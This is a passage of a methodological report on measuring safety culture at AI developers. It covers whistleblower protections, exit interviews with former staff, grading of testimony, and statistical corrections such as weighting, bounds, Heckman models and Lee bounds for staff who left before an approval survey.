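| Meta | Yes | No answer | No answer |

Between the two editions, OpenAI added research collaborators, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers to its list of protected people, but still left the box for former employees unticked. That may be an oversight, since its answer about reporting channels implies that former employees can use some of them. OpenAI also said it has no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones agreed with individuals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the section because nothing had changed since 2025, when it had declined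 to answer.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, so they show what a company permits on paper. In the Future of Life Institute's scoring, no company got any credit for checking for retaliation against whistleblowers for a year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its reporting system works. AIWI wants companies to publish such measurements, including the share of whistleblowers who left after making a report. An assessor should ask for that figure, because comparing it with ordinary turnover would directly test whether people who speak up are more likely to leave.

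California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, protect a "covered employee" of a leading AI developer who reports to the authorities that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act itself. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Debevoise notes that employees who lose their jobs after raising concerns about AI risks may be able to sue under older state laws, such as California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in September 2025.

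Most of these protections apply to reports made inside the company or to a public authority, so they don't cover interviews with a private assessor of safety culture. A former OpenAI or Google DeepMind employee who agreed to an interview could therefore break a confidentiality clause by saying things the company lets them tell a regulator. Whoever commissions the assessment has to deal with this before anyone contacts former employees.

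### How to interview people who have left

The company should first sign a waiver that names the assessor and releases former staff from any confidentiality or non-disparagement clause that would stop them discussing how the company handles risk. The waiver should promise that taking part won't affect their equity, references or chance of being rehired. It can still require them to keep technical secrets, because an interviewee can describe who overruled whom without explaining how a model works. If the company refuses to sign, the assessor should publish the refusal next to the results.

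The outside body that holds the key to the survey codes is a better choice to conduct exit interviews than the developer's personnel department. Giacalone and colleagues recommend a trained interviewer from a neutral department, such as personnel, which is reasonable for questions about pay or training. But a personnel department reports to the executives whose decisions are in question and may have handled the interviewee's dismissal. In Quirk's, a market research magazine, a research firm reports that former employees told its interviewers they would have been less candid with company staff. The firm had an interest in reporting this, but it fits with the rest of the evidence.

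Giacalone and colleagues also advise reading the leaver's file and talking to their supervisor before the interview. An assessor looking into risk should leave both until afterwards and ask the leaver's permission. Otherwise the supervisor learns who is about to talk, and the interviewer arrives with the supervisor's account in mind.

The first exit interview should take place in the last two weeks of employment and can be short. The interviewer asks the core questions from the staff survey, so that the answers are comparable, and takes a private email address and telephone number. König and colleagues point out that employers nearly always shut down a leaver's work address. Without private contact details, a company may have no way to reach people a year later.

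The interviewer should also ask when the person will stop depending on the company's goodwill, for example once a new employer has checked their references or once they can sell their shares. The main interview follows after a fixed interval, such as nine months, so that everyone has had the same time to forget or reconsider. Anyone who still depends on the company at that point gets another call once they no longer do. The interviews should include people the company dismissed, contractors whose work ended and staff who moved off a safety team, with results reported separately for each group.

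The interviewers described in Quirk's opened 45-minute conversations with unthreatening questions such as "What did you like about the job?" and moved slowly towards the bad parts. An interviewer at an AI developer could start the same way and then ask the following questions.

1. When did you first think seriously about leaving, and what had just happened?
2. Was there a decision about risk that you disagreed with? What did you do about it, and what happened then?
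3. Did you ever have a safety concern that you kept to yourself?
4. Which reasons contributed to your leaving, and how much did each one matter?
5. If the company had handled that decision differently, would you have stayed?
6. Did you approve of how the company handled risk when you left? Do you now?
7. Who else saw what you have described, and is there a record of it?

The first question doesn't mention risk, so the interviewer can note whether the person raises it unprompted. The fourth allows several reasons, which avoids the fault in Campion's university records. It can also cover how voluntary the departure was, since Campion argues that departures range from entirely voluntary to entirely forced, with people who agree to quit before being fired somewhere in between. The sixth separates the leaver's opinion on the last day, which belongs in the three-part formula, from an opinion that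 may have changed since.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that includes technology companies, interviewed people from under-represented groups, using open questions about why they had left AI teams or meant to leave. One person left largely because a reorganisation ended interdisciplinary work and people told them to "pick a role". Another described colleagues taking credit for their work on a team that "felt like a war zone". A standard form would probably have recorded the first as a career move and the second as a personality clash. The interviewees also said that managers strongly influenced whether they stayed, which is another reason not to let managers run exit interviews.

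The study also has features that a safety assessor should avoid. It reports themes without counting how many people raised each one, and it combines people who had left with people who only intended to leave. Its questions were about inclusion, so the near absence of safety complaints is weak evidence that the interviewees had none, and an assessor would need to ask about safety at some point.

The assessor should also put the second, third and sixth questions to a random sample of stayers, matched to the leavers by job and length of service. The nurses' exit interviews lacked this comparison. Both groups need the same promises and the same interviewers, or a difference in their answers may only reflect a difference in candour.

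Some former employees won't reply to interview requests. Campion sought data from 634 former university employees and received it from 356 (56%), of whom 325 gave usable answers. An AI developer's former employees may be easier to find because many have public profiles, but critics may be more willing to talk. Suppose that 45 of the 75 critics who left the example company agree to a later interview, along with 28 of the 70 approvers, and that everyone is honest. Approval among those interviewed is 38%, compared with 48% among all leavers, which raises the estimated departure term from 3.7 points to 5.1.

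Exit interviews understate the effect of departures because people are polite in them, but the more honest interviews held later overstate it. The outside body can detect this overstatement by using linked survey answers from before people left to check whether critics were more likely to reply. Without those answers, the assessor should at least publish how many people they tried to reach, how many they found and how many talked.

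### Thirty whistleblowers

Some people report problems without waiting for an exit interview. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. They typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 facts about it.

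At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. The other four cases were unclear. At least ten whistleblowers had a grudge, so at least six had both motives. An employer who calls a critic bitter may therefore be right, but bitterness doesn't make the critic wrong or insincere. Money was a motive in eight cases, though few of the whistleblowers had any prospect of a reward.

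Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation. This is a range because the sources show retaliation in 17 cases and are unclear in three. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Half the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. At least 77% of those who worked for the organisation spoke up while still employed there, so most could have answered a staff survey at the time. Their employers later fired several of them, which would have excluded them from the next survey.

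Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful and famous cases, which makes several of their numbers hard to apply to an AI developer. When a company listens to an internal report and fixes the problem, the case rarely becomes famous, so more than half of all people who raise concerns probably start internally. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve their concerns internally, according to a 2021 SEC report cited by AIWI. But all of them eventually went to the regulator, so that figure also excludes anyone whose employer dealt with the matter.

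The 60% retaliation figure could be too high or too low. Cases with retaliation make better news stories, so a list of notable whistleblowers would include too many of them. But severe retaliation can also keep a case from becoming known. It would therefore be a mistake to tell an engineer that reporting a concern carries a 60% risk of retaliation.

The figures on fear have a similar problem, because they cover only people who spoke out. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 47% worried about the social consequences, and at least 40% doubted that anybody would act. Such worries were probably more common or more intense among those who kept silent. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the sampling, since anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. Two of the four were later identified.

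The AI industry differs from most of the 30 cases in ways that could make people more reluctant to report. Beri and Baker note that it is close-knit and that whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers. The median organisation in their sample had about 38,000 employees. A report from a safety team of twelve would be much easier to trace to its author, even with the name removed.

### Why surveys and public accounts don't balance each other

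A staff survey misses people who left, and some who stayed give reassuring answers. Public accounts mostly come from people with a complaint, because someone who thought the company handled risk well has little reason to write about it, and newspapers would not be very interested. The truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between the survey results and the public accounts.

At the example company, 70% of the original 1,000 staff approved, and a survey of those who remain after a year gives 73.7%. Suppose five former employees publish accounts, all critical. Treating those accounts as a sample would put approval at 0%. Averaging the two estimates gives about 37%, which is much further from the original 70% than the survey result is.

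The errors would cancel only if the assessor weighted the accounts at 5% and the survey at 95%. At a company with the same exit rates where 400 of 1,000 people approved at first, the survey would give 44.4% and the right weight for the accounts would be 10%. The assessor would therefore need to know the true score already to choose the right weight.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many critics a company has. If a company threatens its leavers' shares and all five keep quiet, an assessor who averages the two sources is left with only the survey, and the company's result improves from 37% to 73.7%. A rival that releases everyone from their agreements might get twenty critical accounts and look much worse. An assessor should therefore never compare companies by counting public critics without also comparing what their leavers were free to say.

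A survey can estimate how common a view is if its list of recipients and response rate are adequate. An account from an exit interview or whistleblower can establish that a specific event happened, such as a manager suppressing a test result in March, which a survey of opinions would never reveal. One well-supported account of retaliation is enough to refute a company's statement that it has never retaliated against anyone, but even twenty can't show how often retaliation happens unless the assessor knows how many people raised concerns.

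### Grading an account

An assessor can grade a former employee's account by three tests. *Access* is whether the person took part in the event, watched it or heard about it from others. *Documents* are records made at the time, such as messages, minutes or test results. *Corroboration* is support from someone who didn't get the story from the former employee. The table shows one way to combine the tests.

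| Grade | Access | Documents | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Took part or was present | The assessor has seen dated records | An independent witness, or the company confirms it |
| Probable | Took part or was present | None seen | An independent witness |
| Possible | Took part or was present | None seen | None |
| Lead only | Heard about it | None seen | None |

Cases that fall between the rows need judgement. For example, a dated record can raise an uncorroborated first-hand account to "probable" if it shows the disputed event itself and not just that a meeting took place.

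The grade should apply to each claim separately, because one person may have seen some events and only heard about others. The Partnership on AI interviews contain both kinds of claim. One participant said that colleagues had taken credit for their work, a first-hand account that is "possible" without further evidence. Another said that several people on a different team had taken medical leave because of stress, which is a lead that personnel records could confirm.

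A whistleblower's account can contain claims with very different support, so an assessor who grades it as a whole can misjudge part of it. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in Britain, reported a manager for misconduct and later told an employment tribunal that the company had retaliated and made her redundant. Google dismissed the manager for gross misconduct, which supports her original report. But it denied retaliating, and the judge rejected all three of her claims, according to the Future of Life Institute.

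An assessor shouldn't count a lack of documents heavily against a claim, because a departing employee who copies internal files may be breaking the law or a contract. Since many whistleblowers report internally first, the assessor can ask when the person raised the concern, with whom and in what form, then ask the company for its copy. If the company has a message that matches the date and subject, the claim becomes stronger without the employee having to take anything. If the company has deleted the message or won't look for it, the assessor shouldn't count its absence in the company's favor.

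Assessors can easily overcount corroboration. Five people who sign the same letter may all be relying on one colleague's account of a meeting, so the assessor should ask each of them how they know. The assessor should also weigh how well a company's denial answers the specific claim. A dated copy of a test result contradicts a claim that the test was skipped, but a statement such as "we take safety seriously" doesn't.

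The interviewer has to break some claims down before grading them. No document will prove an opinion such as "the culture is broken," but the interviewer can ask which events led the person to it and grade the claims about those events. Kokotajlo's count of departures from OpenAI's long-term risk staff is easier to grade because OpenAI could check it against its staff list. Testing his view of why the others left would still require their testimony.

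A source's grudge, book contract or large shareholding is a reason to look harder for documents and witnesses, and the assessor should disclose it. Once a claim has both, the source's motive hardly matters, so it isn't one of the tests. The same applies to current staff who defend the company, since they may also own shares.

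## Correcting the score for people who left

An assessor who knows how many people left can work out what the approval score might have been if everyone had stayed to answer. In the 1,000-person example, excluding new hires, 630 of the 855 remaining staff approve of how the company handles risk, so the survey score is 73.7%. The target population is the original 1,000, of whom 700 (70%) approved.

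### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting gives a stayer more weight when similar people were less likely to stay. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) describes the aim as recreating the initial group from the people who can still be reached.

Three-quarters of the critics stayed, so each stayer who disapproved counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 people. Nine-tenths of the approvers stayed, so each stayer who approved counts as 1/0.90, or 1.11 people. The weighted score is

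(630/0.90) / (630/0.90 + 225/0.75) = 700 / (700 + 300) = 70%

This works for any group. If N people start and a share s of them stay, then N × s people remain, and counting each one 1/s times gives N again. For the same reason, Wald divided the number of planes that came back with one hit by the chance of surviving one hit.

The two exit rates come from a survey that links people's earlier answers to the staff list. A company without that link might weight by team instead, as pollsters weight by age and sex, but this can achieve very little. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 are researchers, half of them critics, and the other 600 include 100 critics. If 10% of approvers and 25% of critics leave each group, 180 approvers and 150 critics remain among the researchers, and 450 approvers and 75 critics among the others. Weighting each group back to its original size gives an approval score of 73.2%, which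 removes less than half a point of a 3.7-point error. Researchers left more often, but most of the error comes from critics leaving more often than approvers within each group.

Pollsters know about this limit. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) quotes a review of polling by Prosser and Mellon, who say that weighting easily corrects the results when some demographic groups answer less often than others. It can't correct them when certain kinds of people within a group answer less often, unless the pollster knows what distinguishes those people and how common they are in the population.

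### What the weights assume

Weighting by earlier answers assumes that leavers and stayers who gave the same answer at the first survey would still agree now. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which is a confusing name because it allows leaving to depend on opinion as long as the opinion is on record. If leaving had nothing to do with opinion, the answers would be "missing completely at random" and the survey would need no correction. If leaving depends on something the survey never recorded, such as a later change of mind, the answers are "missing not at random" and the weights can be wrong.

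Suppose 40 of the 70 approvers who left had turned against the company after the first survey. Then 660 of the original 1,000 approve, or 66%, counting stayers' latest answers and leavers' opinions on their last day. The weighted score is still 70%, because the exit rates and the stayers' answers are the same as before. Nobody could detect the error from the survey data. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) warns that reweighting is "not a fail-safe solution" for this kind of reason.

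The weights also apply any change of mind among stayers to people who had already left. If a reform wins over 45 of the 225 critics who stayed, the unweighted score is 78.9%. The weighted calculation counts those 45 as 60 people, which gives a score of 76.0%. The extra 15 are critics who left, counted as if the reform had won them over too. If they left before the reform, or because they thought it was a sham, the better figure is 74.5%.

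Finally, the correction works only if some people of each kind stay. If every critic leaves, none remain to be counted more heavily. If only one in ten stays, each remaining critic counts as ten people, so one person's bad week can noticeably change a team's result.

*Testing selection on observables in parametric models with refreshment samples* (2026) explains that the missing-at-random assumption is generally untestable, but can be tested with a refreshment sample. In a national survey that follows the same people for years, a refreshment sample is a new random sample of the population, taken at a later round. Researchers compare the new sample's answers with the weighted answers of the people who remain. *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) uses such samples to correct for dropout that depends on the missing answers.

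A refreshment sample is a random draw from the staff list saved on the day of the first survey, including people who have since left. New hires don't qualify because they were not on that list. Stayers have already answered, so the assessor only needs to contact leavers. In the first survey, 48% of the 145 leavers approved. If 40 of those who approved later changed their minds, the true figure is 21%. A random sample of 60 leavers, if all of them answered, would have a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect the difference.

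### Worst-case bounds

Bounds are the lowest and highest values the score could take, given every possible answer from the people missing. They require no assumption about why anyone left. The score for the original staff is an average of two groups:

approval = (share who stayed × approval among stayers) + (share who left × approval among leavers)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.855 × 73.7% + 0.145 × L, or 63.0% + 0.145L, where L is approval among leavers. The score is 63.0% if no leavers approved and 77.5% if they all did. The gap between these bounds, 14.5 points, equals the share of the workforce that is missing.

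The statistician William Cochran tried this approach on surveys in 1953 and gave it up because the results were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski revived it, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal analysis to a paper he published in 1989.

Cochran's complaint is fair when most people are missing. Dominitz and Manski apply the method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. Among those who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with the usual margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. But at a company where 85.5% of the original staff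 are still there and all of them answer, the bounds are narrow enough to show, for instance, that a clear majority of the original staff approved.

The bounds assume that every stayer answered honestly, because "worst case" refers only to missing answers. If fear leads 80 of the 225 critics who stayed to say they approve, the survey counts 710 approvers and the bounds become 71.0% and 85.5%. The true figure of 70% is below both.

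Now suppose the assessor reaches 60 of the leavers by the methods used for exit interviews, and 15 of them approve. That brings the known approvers to 645 and leaves 85 people unheard, so the bounds are 64.5% and 73.0%. The upper bound, which assumes that all 85 approve, is below the survey's 73.7%, so the survey overstates approval among the original staff whether or not the 60 are typical of leavers. Assuming they are typical gives an estimate of 66.6%, but this could be too low because critics may be more willing to talk.

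If the assessor reaches no leavers and a fifth of the stayers don't answer, the bounds are much wider, at 50.4% and 82.0%. Of 684 respondents, 504 approve (73.7% again), and 316 people are missing. More of the missing people are stayers who didn't answer (171) than leavers (145), so non-response can matter more than departure. At the 37% response rate of the Federal Aviation Administration's survey, the bounds would be 23% and 92%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

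| Answers the assessor has | Assumption about stayers | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 855 stayers, no leavers | All answered honestly | 63.0% to 77.5% |
| All 855 stayers, 60 leavers | All answered honestly | 64.5% to 73.0% |
| 684 stayers, no leavers | Those who answered were honest; the rest could think anything | 50.4% to 82.0% |

Each additional honest answer narrows the bounds by a tenth of a point, whether it comes from someone who left or from a current employee who had not responded. Current employees are usually easier to reach.

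### Narrower bounds from modest assumptions

For a pollster who has to publish a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds. In the example this is 70.3%, very close to the truth, but only because nearly half the leavers happened to approve. The midpoint would be four points too high if 40 approvers had turned against the company before leaving.

An assumption about the people who left can also narrow the bounds. If an assessor assumes that between 20% and 60% of leavers approve, the score must be between 65.9% and 71.7%. Assuming only that leavers are no more approving than stayers gives bounds of 63.0% and 73.7%, so the survey's own figure becomes the maximum. That assumption is wrong if a rival has been hiring away contented engineers.

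The answer can depend heavily on the assessor's assumption. In the *New York Times* poll, assuming that between 30% and 70% of the people who didn't answer preferred Trump gives an estimate of 50.1%, plus or minus 19.7 points. Assuming instead that they were up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than the people who answered gives 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The second estimate is far more precise only because the second assumption is stronger. Manski's *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse* describes such assumptions as the middle ground between assuming nothing and weighting as if people were missing at random.

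Reasons for leaving can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV in Malawi, where some people had no test result because they had moved away or because staff had collected the data carelessly. The study assumes those reasons were unrelated to whether a person had HIV. Suppose 45 of the 145 leavers lost their jobs when the company closed a sales office. If their opinions matched those of the whole workforce, the assessor can drop them from the calculation, and the bounds for the other 955 people are 66.0% and 76.4%. Dropping them would be a bad mistake if the company had closed a safety team, whose members might well be more critical than everyone else.

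### Finding the assumption that changes the conclusion

The bounds include implausible cases, such as all 145 leavers approving. A sensitivity analysis varies the leavers' assumed approval rate to find the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) suggests that this method may appeal to researchers who struggle to choose a value but can recognise an implausible one.

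| Leavers assumed to approve | Score for the original staff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63.0% |
| 20% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 68.8% |
| 60% | 71.7% |
| 80% | 74.6% |
| 100% | 77.5% |

Different claims about the same company can have different tipping points. "Most of the original staff approve" has none, because it is true even if every leaver disapproved. "At least two-thirds approve" requires at least 37 of the 145 leavers (26%) to approve. "Approval has risen from 70%" requires more than 70 leavers to approve. Only 70 approved at the first survey, so some who disapproved then would have to have changed their minds before they resigned, which is hard to believe.

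The interviews put the two-thirds claim in doubt. For it to be true, at least 22 of the 85 leavers who weren't reached would have to approve. That is 26%, slightly above the 25% (15 of 60) among those interviewed. The claim might still be true if critics were more willing to be interviewed, but an assessor shouldn't publish it as a finding.

The assessor also has to assume an approval rate for stayers who don't answer. If a fifth of stayers don't answer but approve at the same rate as the rest, the tipping point for the two-thirds claim is still about 26%. If only half of these silent stayers approve, it rises to 53%. The assessor should therefore show results for different combinations of assumptions about leavers and silent stayers.

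Medical researchers often do this by shifting the log-odds. The odds of approval are the number who approve divided by the number who don't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) explains this method, called delta adjustment. The researcher predicts the missing answers as if people were missing at random, then shifts the predictions by a chosen amount, delta, and repeats the analysis for several deltas. *Framework for the Treatment And Reporting of Missing data in Observational Studies* (2020) applies the method to a British study of families, shifting the log-odds of smoking by 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and an extreme 10. The researchers chose these shifts after talking to experts and before running the analysis. In the example, stayers' odds of approving are 2.8 to 1. Lowering the log-odds by 1 for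 leavers puts their approval at 51% and the corrected score at 70.4%. Most readers will find it much easier to judge whether half the leavers approved than whether a delta of minus one is reasonable.

*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025), a paper on clinical trials, advises comparing people who dropped out with those who didn't before looking for a tipping point, and not interpreting the tipping point in isolation. A conclusion may look robust only because few people are missing. An assessor should compare leavers' and stayers' jobs, length of service and earlier answers to help judge which values are plausible.

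### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate a group's average when some answers are missing for reasons connected with the answers themselves. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to the work and wages of women, where wages are visible only for those who have jobs. For a staff survey, the model has one equation for approval and one for staying:

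- approval: Y = m + U
- a person stays if g + cW + V is above zero

Here m is average approval in the original workforce, which is what the assessor wants to know. U is everything else that affects a person's approval, and V is everything unrecorded that affects whether they stay. W is a recorded fact that affects whether they stay, and g and c are numbers to be estimated. If people who think better of the company are also more inclined to stay, U and V are correlated, and average approval among stayers is higher than m.

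Heckman assumed that U and V follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two quantities). In that case

average approval among stayers = m + kλ

where k measures how strongly opinion and staying are linked. The quantity λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the share who stay. It is zero if everyone stays and rises as more people leave, to 0.27 when 85.5% stay. Heckman's insight was that selection bias is like the error from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression, so the cure is to estimate λ and put it back in.

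For the whole company this gives 73.7 = m + 0.27k, which has two unknowns, so the assessor needs a second equation. W provides one by splitting the staff into groups that started with the same opinions but left at different rates. Economists call a variable like W an instrument.

Suppose a lottery decides which half of the 1,000 staff can cash in their shares this year. The half that has to wait loses 20 approvers and 15 critics, so 93% stay and 71.0% of them approve. The half that can cash in loses 50 approvers and 60 critics, so 78% stay and 76.9% of them approve. Since the lottery made the two halves alike to begin with, the higher score in the half that lost more people is a sign that critics were leaving. With λ at 0.144 for the first half and 0.380 for the second,

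71.0 = m + 0.144k

76.9 = m + 0.380k

The solution is k = 25 and m = 67.3%. The correction is in the right direction but too large, because opinions in the example don't follow the bell curve Heckman assumed. His equations were designed for quantities such as wages, and versions for yes/no answers depend on a similar assumption. The estimate also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so even with a perfect lottery it is no more precise than the worst-case bounds.

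Researchers can run the model without an instrument by relying entirely on the bell-curve assumption. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that the usual estimates can then be poor, and proposes a less restrictive model that also needs no instrument. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) is more encouraging. It simulated answers on ordered scales and found that the bell-curve model worked in most conditions without an instrument. In real survey data, adding an instrument (how easily people could get online) hardly changed the results. But the method was weakest when few people were missing and selection was strong. A company that loses 15% of its staff, many of them critics, may be in that position.

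### Share-vesting dates as an instrument

A valid instrument has to change who stays without otherwise affecting what people say about the company. Salary, seniority and team all fail because each could plausibly affect opinion directly. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, faced the same problem when studying an American job training programme. Every recorded characteristic that predicted whether someone had a job, such as education or criminal history, might also have affected their wage. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) says more generally that credible instruments are difficult to find.

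Share-vesting dates look promising at first. AI developers pay staff partly in shares or share options that vest after a set period. Someone whose shares vest in March has a reason to stay until then that a colleague whose shares vested in January doesn't have.

Vesting affects when people leave. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that the rate at which option holders quit rose by 88–239% shortly after vesting, while involuntary departures did not rise. When an accounting change led 723 American firms to scrap their vesting periods, voluntary departures among chief executives rose from 5% to 21%, according to *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018). But much of the effect is to delay departures, by three to five months according to Gong and colleagues. *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep,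 2018) found that turnover fell after companies granted options to most of their staff, then rose in the third year by as much as it had fallen. An assessor would therefore have to run the survey soon after one group's vesting date and before the other's.

The harder condition is that vesting must not affect answers directly. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that firms granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting their finances, and that those that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Sloan's *Discussion of* the paper (2016) called this evidence "largely circumstantial", but there is also experimental evidence. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to trade for up to seven weeks before Israel's 2015 election, and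 the voters shifted towards parties that supported the peace process. If holding assets for a few weeks can change how people vote, shares worth more than a house could easily change what an engineer thinks of a product launch. An employee whose shares haven't vested also has more to lose by being identified as a critic.

Vesting dates usually depend on when someone joined, and people who joined an AI developer at different times may have different views about risk. Comparing people hired a few weeks apart would reduce this problem, though at most companies it would leave very few people to compare.

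OpenAI has also abolished the vesting date that was most useful to an assessor. New hires used to wait a year before any shares vested. The company cut this to six months in April 2025, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that it ended the wait altogether that December, after xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Comparing people hired just before and just after the change fails as an instrument, because the new policy could also make people franker in a survey. Its aim, as Nusca reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was to encourage new staff "to take risks without fear of being let go".

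Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 doesn't help correct the score either. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected it to make many employees millionaires. That might change who stays, but the listing affected all the shareholding staff on the same day, so there is no similar group to compare them with.

A more reliable method is to deliberately randomise how hard the assessor tries to get answers from people who left and from current employees who haven't responded. For example, researchers following up an American housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity chose at random which participants to pursue more intensively.

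Payments work similarly. Suppose an assessor offers half the leavers $50 for an interview and the other half $500. In the $50 group, 40% reply, and a quarter of those approve. In the $500 group, 60% reply, and 40% of those approve. If the larger payment only added respondents, it added 20 per hundred leavers, and 14 of those 20 (70%) approved. Leavers who are reluctant to be interviewed would then seem to approve more often than those who are eager, so the assessor should expect the interviews to make leavers look more critical than they are.

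In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues tested this approach on a labour market survey, using official records that also covered non-participants. Participants differed greatly from non-participants, even after correction for observable characteristics, and most existing methods gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. Payments and reminder emails changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions, so people who are reluctant in one way may not resemble those who are reluctant in another. A model that allowed for both kinds of reluctance did better.

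### Lee bounds

Lee developed a different kind of bound for measuring a programme's effect when the programme changes who can be observed. Lee applied it to the Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged Americans aged 16 to 24. Researchers had offered places at random, but they could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training affected who had a job.

The same method can test whether a safety reform raised approval. Suppose a company chooses 500 of its 1,000 staff at random and gives them the right to appeal to the board against a model release. After a year, 450 of them remain, and 342 of those approve (76.0%). Of the other 500, 405 remain, and 288 of those approve (71.1%). The difference is 4.9 points, but the reform may have kept people who would otherwise have left, so the two groups of stayers aren't comparable.

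Lee's procedure removes the extra people from the larger set.

1. Calculate what share of the reform group's stayers are extra. Here 90% stayed with the reform and 81% without it, so the share is (90 − 81)/90, or 10%, which is 45 people.
2. Assume that all 45 approve and remove them. That leaves 297 approvers among 405 people, or 73.3%, which is 2.2 points above the other group.
3. Assume instead that all 45 disapprove and remove them. That leaves 342 approvers among 405 people, or 84.4%, which is 13.3 points above the other group.

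The reform therefore raised approval by between 2.2 and 13.3 points among people who would have stayed either way. Worst-case bounds for all 1,000 people would range from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 20.8. However, Lee bounds don't account for chance variation, and with groups this small the margin of error on the 2.2-point lower bound is about 6 points, so the reform may have had no effect.

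The gain over worst-case bounds was even larger for the Job Corps. Four years after people applied, worst-case bounds on the programme's effect on wages ran from a fall of 75% to a rise of 80%. Lee's method ruled out falls larger than 3.7% and rises larger than 11.2%, even after allowing for chance.

This extra precision depends on random assignment and on monotonicity, which here means that the reform drove away nobody who would otherwise have stayed. Lee notes that monotonicity is fundamentally untestable. It could easily fail at an AI developer, where a right to appeal might keep worried researchers but drive away product engineers who want to release faster. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) lets the direction of the reform's effect on staying differ between groups that the assessor can identify, so the assessor could remove the extra people from the reform group among researchers and from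 the other group among product engineers. That doesn't help if the reform has opposite effects on people in the same job.

Lee bounds also can't correct a single approval score, because they need two randomly assigned groups. Comparing this year's survey with last year's doesn't meet that requirement, since staff weren't randomly assigned to each year and much else may have changed in between.

### A team that lost 14 of its 30 members

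By Kokotajlo's approximate count, 14 of the 30 people on OpenAI's long-term risk staff had left and 16 remained. If a survey found that all 16 approved of how the company handled risk, approval in the original team could be anywhere from 53% (16 of 30) to 100%, depending on the views of the 14 who left.

If 8 of the 16 approved, the bounds would be 27% and 73%, so the survey couldn't show whether most of the original team approved.

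Weighting might conceal the problem. Suppose the team began with 16 approvers and 14 critics, and every critic left. The weighted approval score would be 100%, because no critics remain to be given more weight, even though only 53% of the original team approved.

Each leaver the assessor interviews in this small team narrows the bounds by 3.3 points, compared with 0.1 points in the company of 1,000. If all 16 stayers approve and the assessor reaches 10 of the 14 leavers, of whom 2 approve, the bounds become 60% and 73%. For a team this size, an assessor should try to find every leaver before working on a statistical model.

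### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what data the assessor holds.

| Data held | What to calculate | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers only, with no count of leavers | No correction; publish the score as the opinion of current staff who answered | 73.7% |
| Numbers of leavers and people who didn't answer | Worst-case bounds and a tipping point for each claim | 63.0% to 77.5% if all stayers answer |
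| Exit rates by earlier answer as well | A weighted score, published beside the bounds | 70.0% |
| Answers from some leavers as well | Bounds that include those answers, and a check on the weights | 64.5% to 73.0% |
| Two randomly assigned groups, one with a reform | Lee bounds on the reform's effect | 2.2 to 13.3 points |
| A randomised or otherwise convincing instrument | Heckman's model, published beside the bounds | 67.3%, give or take 7 points |

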